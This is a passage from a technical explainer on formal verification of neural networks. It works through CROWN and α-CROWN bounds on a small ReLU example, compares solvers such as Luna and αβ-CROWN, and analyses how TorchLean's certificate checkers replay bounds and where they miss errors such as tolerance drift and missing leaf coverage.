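where L(x, α) is the linear formula that the backward pass produces. (The paper prints a minimum over α at this point. This must be a slip, since it would select the worst slopes.) The inner minimum is simple, because each input just goes to one end of its range. For the outer maximum the solver uses projected gradient search. It works out how the bound changes with each slope, moves every slope a little in the direction that helps, and puts any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back at the nearest end.

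For m_2, the search starts at CROWN's choice, α = 1, where the bound is −0.2. While α is above 0.5, lowering it raises the bound by the same amount. With steps of 0.3, α falls to 0.7 and then 0.4, and the bound rises to 0.1 and then 0.3, where it stays. For m_1 there is nothing to search, because only the upper line appears in it.

| Method | Bound on m_1 | Bound on m_2 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, each logit separately | −0.4 | −0.7 |
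| IBP on the difference | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| CROWN with its default slope | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| α-CROWN | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| True minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CROWN with its default slope gives a weaker bound on m_2 than IBP on the difference. Since every number in the table is a valid lower bound, a solver can run several methods and keep the highest result for each margin. In this example, IBP on the difference and CROWN with its default slope together already prove the property.

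### What needs trust and what doesn't

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note this only in passing, but it makes certificates of this kind possible. The gradient search may stop too early, settle on a poor solution or compute its gradients wrongly, but if the slopes it returns lie in the permitted range, the worst outcome is a bound too low to be useful. A second program can take the slopes as given and redo the four steps above without knowing how they were found. TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the Lean framework's manual, describes this division of work for α-CROWN, in which the optimiser stays outside Lean and the checker works with a fixed set of slopes.

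A slope α outside the allowed range can produce a false bound. For example, the expression a_1 + 0.5·h_1 equals −0.5 at h_1 = −1. If the solver used α = −0.5, it would replace a_1 with −0.5·h_1, the two terms would cancel, and it would report a lower bound of 0.

The limits l and u matter more, because no simple range test can catch an error in them. Suppose a faulty solver claimed that h_1 never exceeds 0.5. The line through (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is (h_1 + 1)/3. But h_1 = 1 does occur in the box, and there the line's height is 2/3 while the ReLU outputs 1. The line is therefore not an upper bound, and nothing derived from it can be relied on. Unlike the slopes, which the solver is free to choose, l and u are claims about the network and must be proved.

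### Limits for the hidden layers

In the example, IBP finds l and u exactly because h_1 and h_2 are weighted sums of the inputs. From the second hidden layer onwards, its limits are valid but usually loose, and loose limits weaken the final bound. If the solver used limits of −2 and 2 for h_1, the upper line would be 0.5·h_1 + 1, and the bound on m_1 would drop from 0.1 to −0.4.

CROWN therefore treats the input of each hidden ReLU as if it were an output of the network and runs a backward pass from there to find its limits. It does this layer by layer, because each pass needs the limits of all the layers before it. These hidden-layer passes take most of the computation. For m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues give the running time as order m·n³ for the final pass and m²·n³ in total. In 2018 they could bound a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor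 core.

Solvers skip backward passes they don't need. LeCates and Wu write that Luna runs IBP first and keeps the IBP limits wherever they are exact, as in the first layer. It also keeps them for ReLUs that IBP has already shown to be stable, because the replacement for a stable ReLU is exact. It runs a separate backward pass only for layers with unstable ReLUs. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, skips all these intermediate passes but gives weaker bounds.

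In α-CROWN the intermediate passes have slopes too, and the search can adjust all the slopes together. Better slopes in an early layer give tighter limits in a later one, which can turn an unstable ReLU into a stable one and remove its error. This is why Xu, Zhang and colleagues could sometimes get tighter bounds than a linear programming solver, which finds the best bound for limits fixed in advance.

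### Why the solver is a large program

The mathematics so far takes up a few pages. Luna has 20,000 lines of C++, although it supports only about ten kinds of operation and does not split queries into cases. Most of the code handles things that don't arise in the example.

Many real networks have skip connections, in which a value feeds the next layer and also a later one. During the backward pass, such a value receives a coefficient from each place that uses it. The solver has to add these coefficients before it moves on, because the sign of the sum determines which line to use. Luna counts the contributions still to come for each node and waits until the count is zero. The solver must also add each constant only once. If a constant travelled along both branches, the solver would add it twice where they meet. Counting the 0.6 in z_0 twice, for example, would raise the bound on m_1 from 0.1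 to 0.7, which is above the true minimum and therefore false.

Each type of operation also needs its own lines, which are easy to find for ReLU but harder for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. When the sigmoid's input can have either sign, the upper line has to pass through the left end of the curve and touch it further to the right. No formula gives the point of contact, so Luna finds it by repeated halving in a table of precomputed values. The result is approximate, and an error in the wrong direction makes the line cut through the curve.

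auto_LiRPA, the Python library inside αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, covers far more, including recurrent networks, transformers, pooling and trigonometric functions. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, designed it so that users don't have to derive bounds by hand for each new network. They compare the backward pass to backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in training, but call their algorithm significantly more complicated. They also prove that it is sound, on the assumption that the rule for each operation is correct. The average-pooling bug that SoundnessBench exposed was in one of these rules. The theorem was true, but its assumption failed for that operation.

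When searching for slopes, Luna keeps separate slopes for each backward pass, and for lower and upper bounds, because a slope that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. The search optimizes only the final bound, so it may loosen a hidden unit's limit when that temporarily helps, and looser limits can make more ReLUs unstable. LeCates and Wu prevent this by keeping the tightest limit found so far for each unit. This is safe because each limit was valid when the solver computed it, but the limits used in the last round may then come from slopes that the search has since overwritten. To justify its answer later, a solver has to store those older slopes as well.

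Fast solvers also run on graphics processors and handle many queries at once. This matters most when one bound for the whole box isn't good enough. If the constant in z_0 were 0.4 instead of 0.6, m_1 would still never fall below 0.4, but the CROWN bound would be −0.1, and no choice of slope could raise it. The solver would then have to split the query, for instance by the sign of h_1, and bound each part separately. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) made it possible to do this within the backward pass. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on αβ-CROWN, says that one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes simultaneously.

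LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of the other leading tools, hold only up to rounding error. Luna comes with more than 45 test files. One test confirms that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test network. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but an unsound lower bound would easily pass, because a bound that is too high also looks tight.

### How strong the solvers are

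The organisers of VNN-COMP write that the top performers in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, αβ-CROWN won both tracks in 2026, with 2,344.0 points to Vibecheck's 2,278.6 in the main track and 600 to 574 in the other. In the main track it answered 3,164 queries, 1,982 with a claimed proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. PyRAT, in third place, returned 1,586 claimed proofs. αβ-CROWN can now also add linear constraints to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to an exact optimiser.

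αβ-CROWN failed to solve 18 of the 60 robustness queries in a new benchmark within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query, even though the benchmark's six image classifiers had been trained to be easy to verify. The queries allowed each pixel to change by between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full range. They were chosen to vary in difficulty after αβ-CROWN had been run on 10,000 queries per network, and they include three unsolved queries for each network.

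Tests of Luna show how the bounding step performs without splitting. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 main benchmarks of the 2025 competition, with 20 rounds of slope search for both. On ordinary processors, Luna was faster on all 11 and finished 1,974 of 2,004 queries within five minutes, against 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. Part of this advantage is startup time, because auto_LiRPA takes almost five seconds to start and averaged 5.1 seconds on the largest set, which has 1,046 small queries. Startup time explains little of the gap on a set of larger image classifiers, where Luna took 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA took 137. With a graphics processor, both tools finished every query, and Luna was typically two to three times as fast. A query counted as finished if the tool returned bounds, but many of those bounds may have been too weak to prove anything.

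Luna and auto_LiRPA implement the same method and ran with the same number of rounds and step size, but their bounds often differed. Luna's were tighter on average on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly looser on two. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the average distance between lower and upper bound was 867 for Luna and 883 for auto_LiRPA. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences on these networks to small details, such as the order of operations, which lead the two searches to different slopes. A checker therefore needs the slopes that the solver used, because it can't test the solver's bound by running its own search and comparing the results.

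## What does a certificate contain, and how does a small checker replay it?

A certificate in TorchLean's node format contains the solver's slopes and the bounds that follow from them, with one entry for each step of the network's computation. The checker goes through the steps in order, recomputes each entry from the earlier entries and the network's weights, and rejects the certificate if any entry doesn't match. This replay involves no search, so the checker needs none of the solver's optimisation code.

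### The graph behind the certificate

The producer and the checker must agree on what the steps are. TorchLean represents a network as a computation graph, a list of nodes that each stand for one operation. George and colleagues give every node a number, a tag that names its operation, a list of its parents (the nodes whose values it uses) and the shape of its output. Parents always have smaller numbers than their children, so a program that visits the nodes in numerical order (a topological order) has every value it needs when it reaches a node. The weights and the input box are in a separate table.

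Lean has one definition of what each tag means, and both the code that runs the network and the theorems about bounds use it. This protects against mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA's average pooling, at least for operations whose bound rule has been proved correct. If the definition takes the window's step into account, nobody can prove that a rule that ignores the step is correct. The user supplies the graph, the weights and the box, and the certificate contains none of them.

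For the margin z_0 − z_1, the running example needs four nodes:

- node 0: the input x = (x_1, x_2)
- node 1: h = (x_1 − x_2, x_1 + x_2), a linear operation
- node 2: a = ReLU(h)
- node 3: m = a_2 − a_1 + 0.6, a linear operation

Node 3 already includes the subtraction of the two logits. The basic robustness theorem of George and colleagues bounds each logit separately, which would give −0.4 here, too low to prove robustness.

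### The five fields

TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta* documents the file, which uses the plain-text format JSON. It has five fields, and all except the first hold one entry per node:

- `ctx` gives the number of the input node and how many coordinates the input has. Every formula in the certificate is a formula in these coordinates.
- `ibp` gives a lower and an upper limit for each value at the node. The checker needs these intervals to tell which ReLUs are unstable and to draw their upper lines.
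- `crown` gives two affine maps, L(x) = A_L·x + c_L and U(x) = A_U·x + c_U, and claims that the node's value lies between them for every x in the box. An affine map is a linear formula plus a constant. The file stores the four parts as `loA`, `loC`, `hiA` and `hiC`.
- `alpha` gives the slope of the lower line for each unstable ReLU.
- `beta`, which is optional, gives each ReLU a phase: 1 for active (its input is never negative), −1 for inactive (its input is never positive) and 0 for no claim.

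The last field is named after β-CROWN, where β stands for parameters that the solver optimises, but the field contains only phases. If the solver hasn't split the query, the phases add no information, because the checker accepts a phase only if the interval already implies it.

### Replaying the example

The checker does the following for each node in turn:

1. Confirm that the entry has the right dimensions and that all the node's parents have entries.
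2. Recompute the node's intervals from its parents' intervals by IBP, and compare them with the claimed intervals.
3. Recompute the two affine maps and compare them with the claimed maps. For the lower map of a linear node, multiply each positive weight by the parent's lower map and each negative weight by the parent's upper map, then add the bias. For the upper map, swap the two. At a ReLU, first check that α lies between 0 and 1 and that the phase fits the interval. Then apply the lower line to the parent's lower map and the upper line to the parent's upper map.

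After the last node, the checker minimises the margin's lower map over the user's box and accepts the certificate if the result is positive.

The certificate for the example consists of a slope α of 0 for a_1, and phases of 0 for a_1 and 1 for a_2.

| Node | Value | Interval | Lower map | Upper map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x_1 | 0 to 1 | x_1 | x_1 |
| 0 | x_2 | 0 to 1 | x_2 | x_2 |
| 1 | h_1 | −1 to 1 | x_1 − x_2 | x_1 − x_2 |
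| 1 | h_2 | 0 to 2 | x_1 + x_2 | x_1 + x_2 |
| 2 | a_1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.5 |
| 2 | a_2 | 0 to 2 | x_1 + x_2 | x_1 + x_2 |
| 3 | m | −0.4 to 2.6 | 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + 0.1 | x_1 + x_2 + 0.6 |

In the file, the `crown` entry for node 2 has `loA` = [[0, 0], [1, 1]], `loC` = [0, 0], `hiA` = [[0.5, −0.5], [1, 1]] and `hiC` = [0.5, 0]. The check goes as follows:

- Node 0: the intervals equal the user's box, and each map is the coordinate itself.
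- Node 1: the lowest value of x_1 − x_2 is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. The sum x_1 + x_2 lies between 0 and 2. The maps follow from the weights.
- Node 2, first unit: the interval from −1 to 1 contains both signs, so the ReLU is unstable, and phase 0 is correct. The slope 0 is allowed and gives the lower map 0. The upper line is 0.5·h_1 + 0.5, and applying it to the upper map of h_1 gives 0.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.5.
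- Node 2, second unit: the interval of h_2 starts at 0, so the phase "active" is justified, and a_2 takes over the maps of h_2.
- Node 3: a_1 has weight −1, so the lower map uses its upper map: (x_1 + x_2) − (0.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.5) + 0.6 = 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + 0.1. The upper map uses the lower map of a_1, which is 0.
- Margin: both coefficients of the lower map are positive, so its minimum is 0.1, at (0, 0). The checker accepts.

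This is the same formula the solver found by working backwards from the margin. The certificate instead expresses each node as a function of the input, going forwards through the network. For some networks the two directions give different bounds.

### Why local checks are enough

The checker examines only one node and its parents at a time. For these local checks to prove something about the whole network, each recomputation rule must be locally sound. This means that for every input x in the box, if each parent's value lies in its interval and between its two maps, then the node's value lies in the recomputed interval and between the recomputed maps.

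For a linear node, suppose each parent value v_j satisfies L_j(x) ≤ v_j ≤ U_j(x). Then w_j·v_j is at least w_j·L_j(x) if w_j is positive, and at least w_j·U_j(x) if w_j is negative. Adding these inequalities and the bias gives the recomputed lower map, and the upper map works the same way. For an unstable ReLU with upper line s·h + t, the slope s is positive, so

ReLU(h) ≤ s·h + t ≤ s·U(x) + t.

The first inequality holds only if h lies in its interval, so the intervals and the maps have to be proved together. The lower bound is ReLU(h) ≥ α·h ≥ α·L(x), because α lies between 0 and 1. For a ReLU that is active or inactive throughout its interval, the output is h or 0 respectively, and the rule is exact.

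Now suppose the checker has accepted a certificate. Fix any input x in the box. Induction on the node numbers shows that every node's claimed bounds hold at x:

- The input node's interval is the user's box, and its maps return x itself, so its bounds hold.
- Take a later node and assume that the claimed bounds hold for all nodes with smaller numbers. These include its parents. By local soundness, the recomputed bounds hold for this node. The claimed bounds are no tighter than the recomputed ones, since the comparison would otherwise have failed, so they hold too.

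For the margin node, this means m(x) ≥ L(x), and the final test showed that L(x) is positive everywhere in the box. Since x was arbitrary, the margin is positive throughout the box.

George and colleagues prove the interval part of this argument in Lean. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* contains a Lean theorem for the affine maps, but the theorem assumes local soundness, which must still be proved for each operation. Entries may be empty, and both theorems cover only the nodes with nonempty entries. A certificate whose entries are all empty contains no bounds, so the checker must require a nonempty entry for the margin.

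### Two certificates that fail

Suppose a faulty producer uses the line 0.4·h_1 + 0.4 as the upper bound on a_1, so the certificate contains the upper map 0.4·x_1 − 0.4·x_2 + 0.4. At the input (1, 0), h_1 is 1 and the ReLU outputs 1, but the line gives 0.8, so the bound is false. The checker recomputes the upper map as 0.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.5, which is 0.2 higher at that input, and rejects the certificate.

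With the false line, the lower bound on the margin would have been 0.2, which is valid because the real minimum is 0.6. The checker still rejects the certificate because it tests each step and one of the steps is wrong. In another network, the same step could lead to a false bound. If the margin were 0.9 − a_1, the false line would give a lower bound of 0.1, although the margin is −0.1 at (1, 0).

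In the second false certificate, the producer marks a_1 as active although the interval of h_1 runs from −1 to 1. The phase "active" requires a lower limit of at least 0, so the checker rejects the certificate. Without this test, the checker would replace a_1 with h_1 everywhere. At (0, 1), a_1 would then be −1, which no ReLU can output, and the margin's lower map would give 2.6 instead of the true 1.6.

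A producer could try to get around the phase test by also falsifying the interval. If the margin is 0.6 − a_1, for example, the certificate could claim that h_1 lies between −1 and 0 and mark the ReLU as inactive. The phase then fits the interval, a_1 becomes 0, and the margin bound is 0.6, although the margin is −0.4 at (1, 0). A checker can detect this only by recomputing the intervals. According to TorchLean's documentation, its CROWN node checker accepts when the affine maps agree, and *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* describes the intervals as "trusted-for-this-theorem". A separate checker, *IBPNodeCert*, recomputes the intervals node by node. A user needs both checks, which the algorithm above includes.

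### Looser claims and tighter claims

A claimed bound can be looser than the recomputed one without invalidating the proof. For example, the producer could have used the line 0.55·h_1 + 0.55, which is a valid upper bound on the ReLU because it lies on or above the standard line throughout the interval. The margin's lower map would then be 0.45·x_1 + 1.55·x_2 + 0.05, and the property would still hold with a bound of 0.05.

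The checker has to reject a tighter claim if it has no proof of it, even if the claim is true. The margin in the example is never below 0.6, so a producer could truthfully claim the constant 0.6 as its lower map. But the entries for node 2 allow a_1 to be as large as 0.5 at (0, 0), where the margin would be only 0.1.

This also affects bounds that a solver has derived correctly. Let p = 2·a_1 and q = a_1 be separate nodes, and let the margin be p − q, which equals a_1 and is never negative. A backward pass adds the coefficients 2 and −1 before it chooses a line. Their sum, 1, is positive, so the pass uses the lower line, and with α = 0 it gets a bound of 0. The node certificate bounds p from below and q from above with different lines, and no choice of α gives a bound better than −0.5. If the producer records the solver's bound of 0, a forward replay rejects it.

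For intervals, the rule "looser but not tighter" means that the claimed lower limit must not exceed the recomputed one, and the claimed upper limit must not be below the recomputed one. For affine upper maps, the checker should subtract the recomputed map from the claimed one and minimise the difference over the box. The claim passes if the minimum is at least 0. Comparing the entries one by one would reject some valid maps. For example, the valid map 0.55·x_1 − 0.55·x_2 + 0.55 has a smaller coefficient for x_2 than the recomputed map does, yet it is nowhere lower in the box. The difference is 0.05·x_1 − 0.05·x_2 + 0.05, whose minimum is 0, so the claim passes. For the false line 0.4·h_1 + 0.4, the minimum is −0.2, so the claim fails.

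George and colleagues state the one-sided rule for intervals in their appendix, where they also write that the checker accepts only bounds that match the recomputed ones after rounding both to a fixed grid. According to the documentation, TorchLean's *Common Certificate Helpers*, the checker tests whether each number in the file equals the recomputed number up to an absolute tolerance. This rule rejects the looser line above, and so rejects some valid certificates, but that does not make the checker unsound. The rule also accepts claims that are slightly too tight, and these errors can accumulate.

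### The margin that a tolerance requires

Let τ be the tolerance, and suppose that a producer shifts every number by τ in the direction that makes the bounds too tight. In the example an affine map has two coefficients and a constant, and neither input exceeds 1, so a map can be wrong by up to 3τ at any input. If the entries for the input node are exact, the errors grow as follows:

- Node 1: the maps are wrong by up to 3τ and the intervals by up to τ.
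- Node 2: the upper map of a_1 inherits up to 3τ from node 1, up to τ from the interval behind the upper line, and adds 3τ of its own, for a total of 7τ.
- Node 3: the margin combines two maps that are each wrong by up to 7τ and adds 3τ, which makes 17τ.

A safe checker would therefore require a margin bound above 17τ instead of 0. With τ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.000017, which is negligible next to 0.1.

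The required margin grows quickly with the size of the network. For a network with two hidden layers and 784 input pixels that may each reach 1, the same calculation gives about 174,000τ, or 0.17 for τ = 10⁻⁶, if the absolute weights in each row add up to 10 in every layer after the first. Rounding in a file from an honest producer would cause a far smaller error, because it goes in both directions. But a malicious producer could make all the errors go in the same direction, and a checker that tests only for a positive margin could then accept a false bound.

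The reason given for the tolerance in TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCert* is that the file stores numbers as decimals. Decimals alone don't make a tolerance necessary, since 17 significant digits are enough to restore a 64-bit floating-point number exactly. A stronger reason is that two programs may add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. Either of two changes would make the tolerance harmless. The producer could loosen each bound slightly before writing it, so that the checker could apply the one-sided rule with no tolerance. Alternatively, the checker could carry its own recomputed bounds forward from node to node, instead of using the parents' entries in the certificate as TorchLean's checkers do. The comparison would then only help to find bugs, and the proof wouldn't depend on it. With either change, rounding in the checker's own arithmetic would remain a separate problem.

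### How much should the producer write down?

If the checker can recompute every bound, the producer could leave most of them out of the certificate, which is large when written in full. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 units has about 2.9 million weights and 6,144 hidden values (one before and one after each ReLU). Each hidden value needs two maps of 785 numbers, so the full certificate for a single input box holds 9.6 million numbers. At 20 characters each, they take up nearly 200 megabytes.

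The table gives approximate counts for one margin of this network. The last column shows where the limits on the hidden ReLUs come from.

| The producer sends | Numbers sent | Multiplications in the check | Hidden limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward bounds | 9.6 million | 3.3 billion | IBP |
| Slopes for the margin only | up to 3,072 | 9 million | IBP |
| Slopes for the margin and for every hidden limit | up to 6.3 million | 5.4 billion | as tight as the solver's |

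Sending all the bounds lets the checker test the nodes in any order, or all at once, because each test uses only claims already in the file. When a certificate fails, the checker can also identify the node where its result disagrees with the solver's. Sending the bounds doesn't save the checker any work, since it recomputes them anyway.

A certificate that contains only the slopes is much smaller. The second row of the table is for a checker that computes the hidden limits by IBP and then does one backward pass for the margin, which takes about one multiplication per weight.

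In practice, the slopes for the margin haven't been enough. On the 30 queries about digits mentioned earlier, Lean still proved only 6 properties after George and colleagues imported optimised slopes. They conclude that better results need tighter intermediate bounds or splitting. To confirm the solver's tighter intermediate bounds, the checker must repeat the backward passes that produced them. If each pass has its own slopes, the certificate grows to millions of numbers again, as the last row shows.

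The producer could also send only its final answer, such as "the margin is at least 0.1". A checker can then make a structural check, which confirms that the file is consistent and that 0.1 is positive. But the user must still trust the producer's calculation of 0.1, as TorchLean acknowledges for files of this type. Alternatively, a checker can compute the bounds itself, without any help from the solver. LeanCert, a Lean library with verified interval propagation and linear relaxations, goes in this direction. Such a checker is a small verifier, and without the solver's slopes it will miss some bounds that the solver found.

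The choice has little effect on the size of the checker, because every version that confirms the bounds needs a rule for each operation, and comparing entries adds only a little code. The best compromise seems to be sending the slopes, including those for the hidden limits that matter, and letting the checker propagate its own bounds through the network. This avoids both the longest files and the tolerance.

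### Certificates made of multipliers

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to make the checker smaller by taking the bound rules out of it. The CROWN bound on m from the example can be written as a single equation:

m − 0.1 = 1·(a_2 − h_2) + 1·(0.5·h_1 + 0.5 − a_1) + 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2.

Substituting the definitions of m, h_1 and h_2 confirms that both sides equal a_2 − a_1 + 0.5. On the right, every bracket and input is at least 0 and has a positive multiplier, so m ≥ 0.1. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and the four inequalities they belong to. A program can check the combination using only multiplication and addition, and with exact fractions it needs no tolerance. It must also confirm the four inequalities. The one for a_1 depends on the interval of h_1, which needs a separate proof.

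*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds such a system. Every propagation step produces a certificate with rational numbers, and an exact checker confirms it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the idea to lower bounds from linear programming. Checking takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions, which can get long because multiplying them through many layers adds digits. The paper supports its claims with a worked example and makes none about performance.

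A verifier called ny already writes CROWN bounds in this form. Its repository shows a certificate for the claim that an output stays below 2, which uses multipliers such as 1/2 and no floating-point numbers. According to the project, a separate program replays these certificates from start to finish.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) works with proofs that combine multipliers and local rules. Each step records a known bound, the multipliers that justify it, and a new bound that follows from it through a ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 0, its output is at most 0. A checker for such proofs needs rules for how a ReLU behaves, but it doesn't need the solver's method for choosing its lines.

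## How are proofs checked when the solver splits the problem into cases?

A single CROWN bound for the whole input box is often too weak to prove a true property. The solver then splits the query into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound still isn't positive. This method is called branch and bound. Its certificate must prove a bound for every leaf (a case that the solver doesn't split further) and prove that the leaves together cover the original box.

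### Cutting the input box

The simplest split cuts the range of one input in two. Smaller boxes give narrower intervals for the hidden units, so the lines bounding each ReLU are tighter. In the running example, CROWN gives a lower bound of 0.1 for the margin m_1 = a_2 − a_1 + 0.6 over the box [0, 1]², although the true minimum is 0.6. Cutting both inputs at 0.5 divides this box into four quadrants.

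| x_1 | x_2 | Range of h_1 | Lower formula for m_1 | Bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2·x_2 + 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0 | x_1 + x_2 + 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5·x_1 + 1.5·x_2 + 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.6 |

In two of the quadrants, h_1 can't change sign, so the bound is exact. In the other two, the ReLU is still unstable, but its interval is half as wide, and the upper line's maximum error falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The lowest of the four bounds, 0.35, holds for the whole box.

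Splitting into cases makes a proof possible for the variant from the section on solvers, where the constant in z_0 was 0.4 and no choice of slope could raise the bound above −0.1. For that network, every bound in the table drops by 0.2, but all four are still positive.

Boxes on the diagonal x_1 = x_2 contain inputs with both signs of h_1, however small the boxes get. The bound for a diagonal box with side s has an error of at most s/2, so the bounds approach the true minima as the boxes shrink. If the margin is positive everywhere, a finite number of cuts is therefore enough, but that number can be enormous. For example, cutting each of 784 pixels once would give 2^784 boxes. Input cuts suit networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which take five measurements.

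### Do the leaves cover the box?

If every input in the box lies in some leaf, and the margin is positive throughout each leaf, then the margin is positive throughout the box. A checker that has confirmed the bounds still has to confirm that the leaves cover the box.

The easiest way is to store the cuts instead of the leaf boxes. For the four quadrants, the certificate would contain three cuts:

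1. Cut the user's box at x_1 = 0.5.
2. Cut the left half at x_2 = 0.5.
3. Cut the right half at x_2 = 0.5.

The checker works out the leaf boxes from these cuts. Every input satisfies x_1 ≤ 0.5 or x_1 ≥ 0.5, so it lies in at least one half, and the same holds at every later cut. Following the cuts from the root therefore always leads to a leaf that contains the input. If the producer leaves out one side of a cut, the tree is incomplete and the checker rejects it. A tree with n leaves has only n − 1 cuts, so storing them adds little to the file. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the same principle for Marabou, where each split in the search creates a matching split in the proof tree.

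Coverage is harder to check if the certificate only lists the leaf boxes. The checker can add up their volumes and compare the total with the volume of the root box. Each quadrant has a quarter of the root's area, so omitting one leaves the total a quarter short. The checker must also confirm that no two boxes overlap except at their edges, because otherwise a producer could omit one quadrant and list another twice. The volumes need exact arithmetic. If each of 784 pixels has a range of 0.02, the volume of the root box is about 10^−1332, which 64-bit floating point rounds to 0. Expressing each leaf's volume as a fraction of the root's avoids such small numbers. If the boxes may overlap freely, testing coverage in many dimensions is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula is always true.

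Rounding can also leave gaps between leaves. If a cut at one third is rounded to 0.333 where one leaf ends and 0.334 where the next begins, no leaf covers the strip between them. A tree prevents this because both sides of a cut share a single number.

### TorchLean's leaf format

TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* documents a small format for importing the results of αβ-CROWN, called `abcrown_leaf_cert_v0_1`. It lists leaves and has no tree. αβ-CROWN runs its search outside Lean, and an exporter writes one entry for each final box. The file gives the number of inputs, the limits of the root box, and six fields per leaf:

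- `lo` and `hi` are the lower and upper limits of the leaf's box.
- `lb` contains the lower bounds that the solver found.
- `threshold` contains the values that those bounds have to exceed.
- `witness_idx` is the position of a bound that exceeds its threshold, and `witness_margin` is the difference between the two.

For the first quadrant in the table, `lb` would be [0.35], `threshold` would be [0], and `witness_margin` would be 0.35.

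TorchLean's checker confirms that each leaf lies inside the root box, that the arrays have matching lengths, and that at least one bound in each leaf exceeds its threshold. This check is structural and doesn't recompute the bounds in `lb`, so users still have to trust the solver for those.

Because the file contains no weights, a producer can make up a bound that the checker will accept. For example, a single leaf equal to the root box, with `lb` = [1] and `threshold` = [0], passes for any network. TorchLean's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate*, the programmers' reference for the checker, recommends using the checker to test file export and import and to review certificates. It is useful for those purposes, but its acceptance of a file doesn't prove anything about a network.

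TorchLean's developers describe a possible extension that would recompute each bound on the leaf's box and compare it with the bound in the file. The replay check from the previous section could do this if it used the leaf's box instead of the user's. But recomputing the bounds would not be enough, because the documented tests don't check whether the leaf boxes together cover the user's box.

If the quadrant [0, 0.5]² is deleted from the example, the other three leaves still pass. The root box also stays [0, 1]², so it doesn't reveal the omission. The exporter computes it from the smallest and largest limits among the leaves, and the remaining quadrants still reach from 0 to 1 in both inputs. The test that each leaf lies inside the root box can therefore fail only if something damages the file later.

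The missing quadrant can hide a real error. Changing the constant in z_2 from 0.3 to 0.8 gives m_2 = 0.5·a_2 + a_1 − 0.2. At (0, 0), the network now gives class 0 a logit of 0.6 and class 2 a logit of 0.8, so it misclassifies that input. On the other three quadrants, in the order of the table, m_2 has valid lower bounds of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3, and the bounds on m_1 are unchanged. A file with these three leaves contains only true, positive bounds, so a checker that recomputed every bound would still accept a false property.

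This can happen without a malicious producer, for example if a solver runs out of time and exports only the boxes it has finished. If those boxes cover only the left half of the intended box, the derived root shrinks to that half, and a user who compares it with the intended box will notice. But a leaf missing from the interior doesn't change the root, so the comparison won't reveal it.

According to its documentation as of May 2026, TorchLean has no coverage test. The developers have since reorganised the code, and a later version may include one. Their current project description, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, warns that a checker's acceptance guarantees something about the network only when combined with a theorem that the checker is sound. A checker that doesn't test coverage can't be proved sound unless the theorem assumes coverage.

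### When one bound isn't enough

The leaf checker accepts a leaf if at least one bound exceeds its threshold. Whether this is the right test depends on the property. It is right for the ACAS Xu property that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The network violates this property only if that advice scores better than all four alternatives, so a leaf is safe if one alternative scores better than "clear of conflict" throughout it. One sufficient bound per leaf therefore proves the property, even if different leaves rely on different alternatives.

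For robustness, by contrast, the bad outcome is that class 0 fails to beat rival 1 *or* fails to beat rival 2, so a proof needs both margins to be positive. In the modified network with the constant 0.8, CROWN can prove m_1 ≥ 0.1 and m_2 ≥ −0.2 over the whole box. A file with a single leaf, `lb` = [0.1, −0.2] and `threshold` = [0, 0] passes the leaf test because 0.1 is greater than 0. The file's bounds are correct and its leaf covers the box, but the network still classifies (0, 0) as class 2.

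TorchLean's reference accurately describes a successful test as refuting one unsafe constraint, which is not enough to prove robustness. To prove robustness, the solver can export a separate certificate for each rival class, each with one bound per leaf, or the checker can require every bound to exceed its threshold. A general property can combine both patterns, with several alternative bad outcomes that each consist of several inequalities. The proof then has to refute one inequality from each alternative. The leaf file doesn't record how its bounds combine, so the checker has to take this from the user's property. It should take the thresholds from there too, because if the file set a threshold of −1, a bound of −0.2 would pass.

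### Cases based on a ReLU

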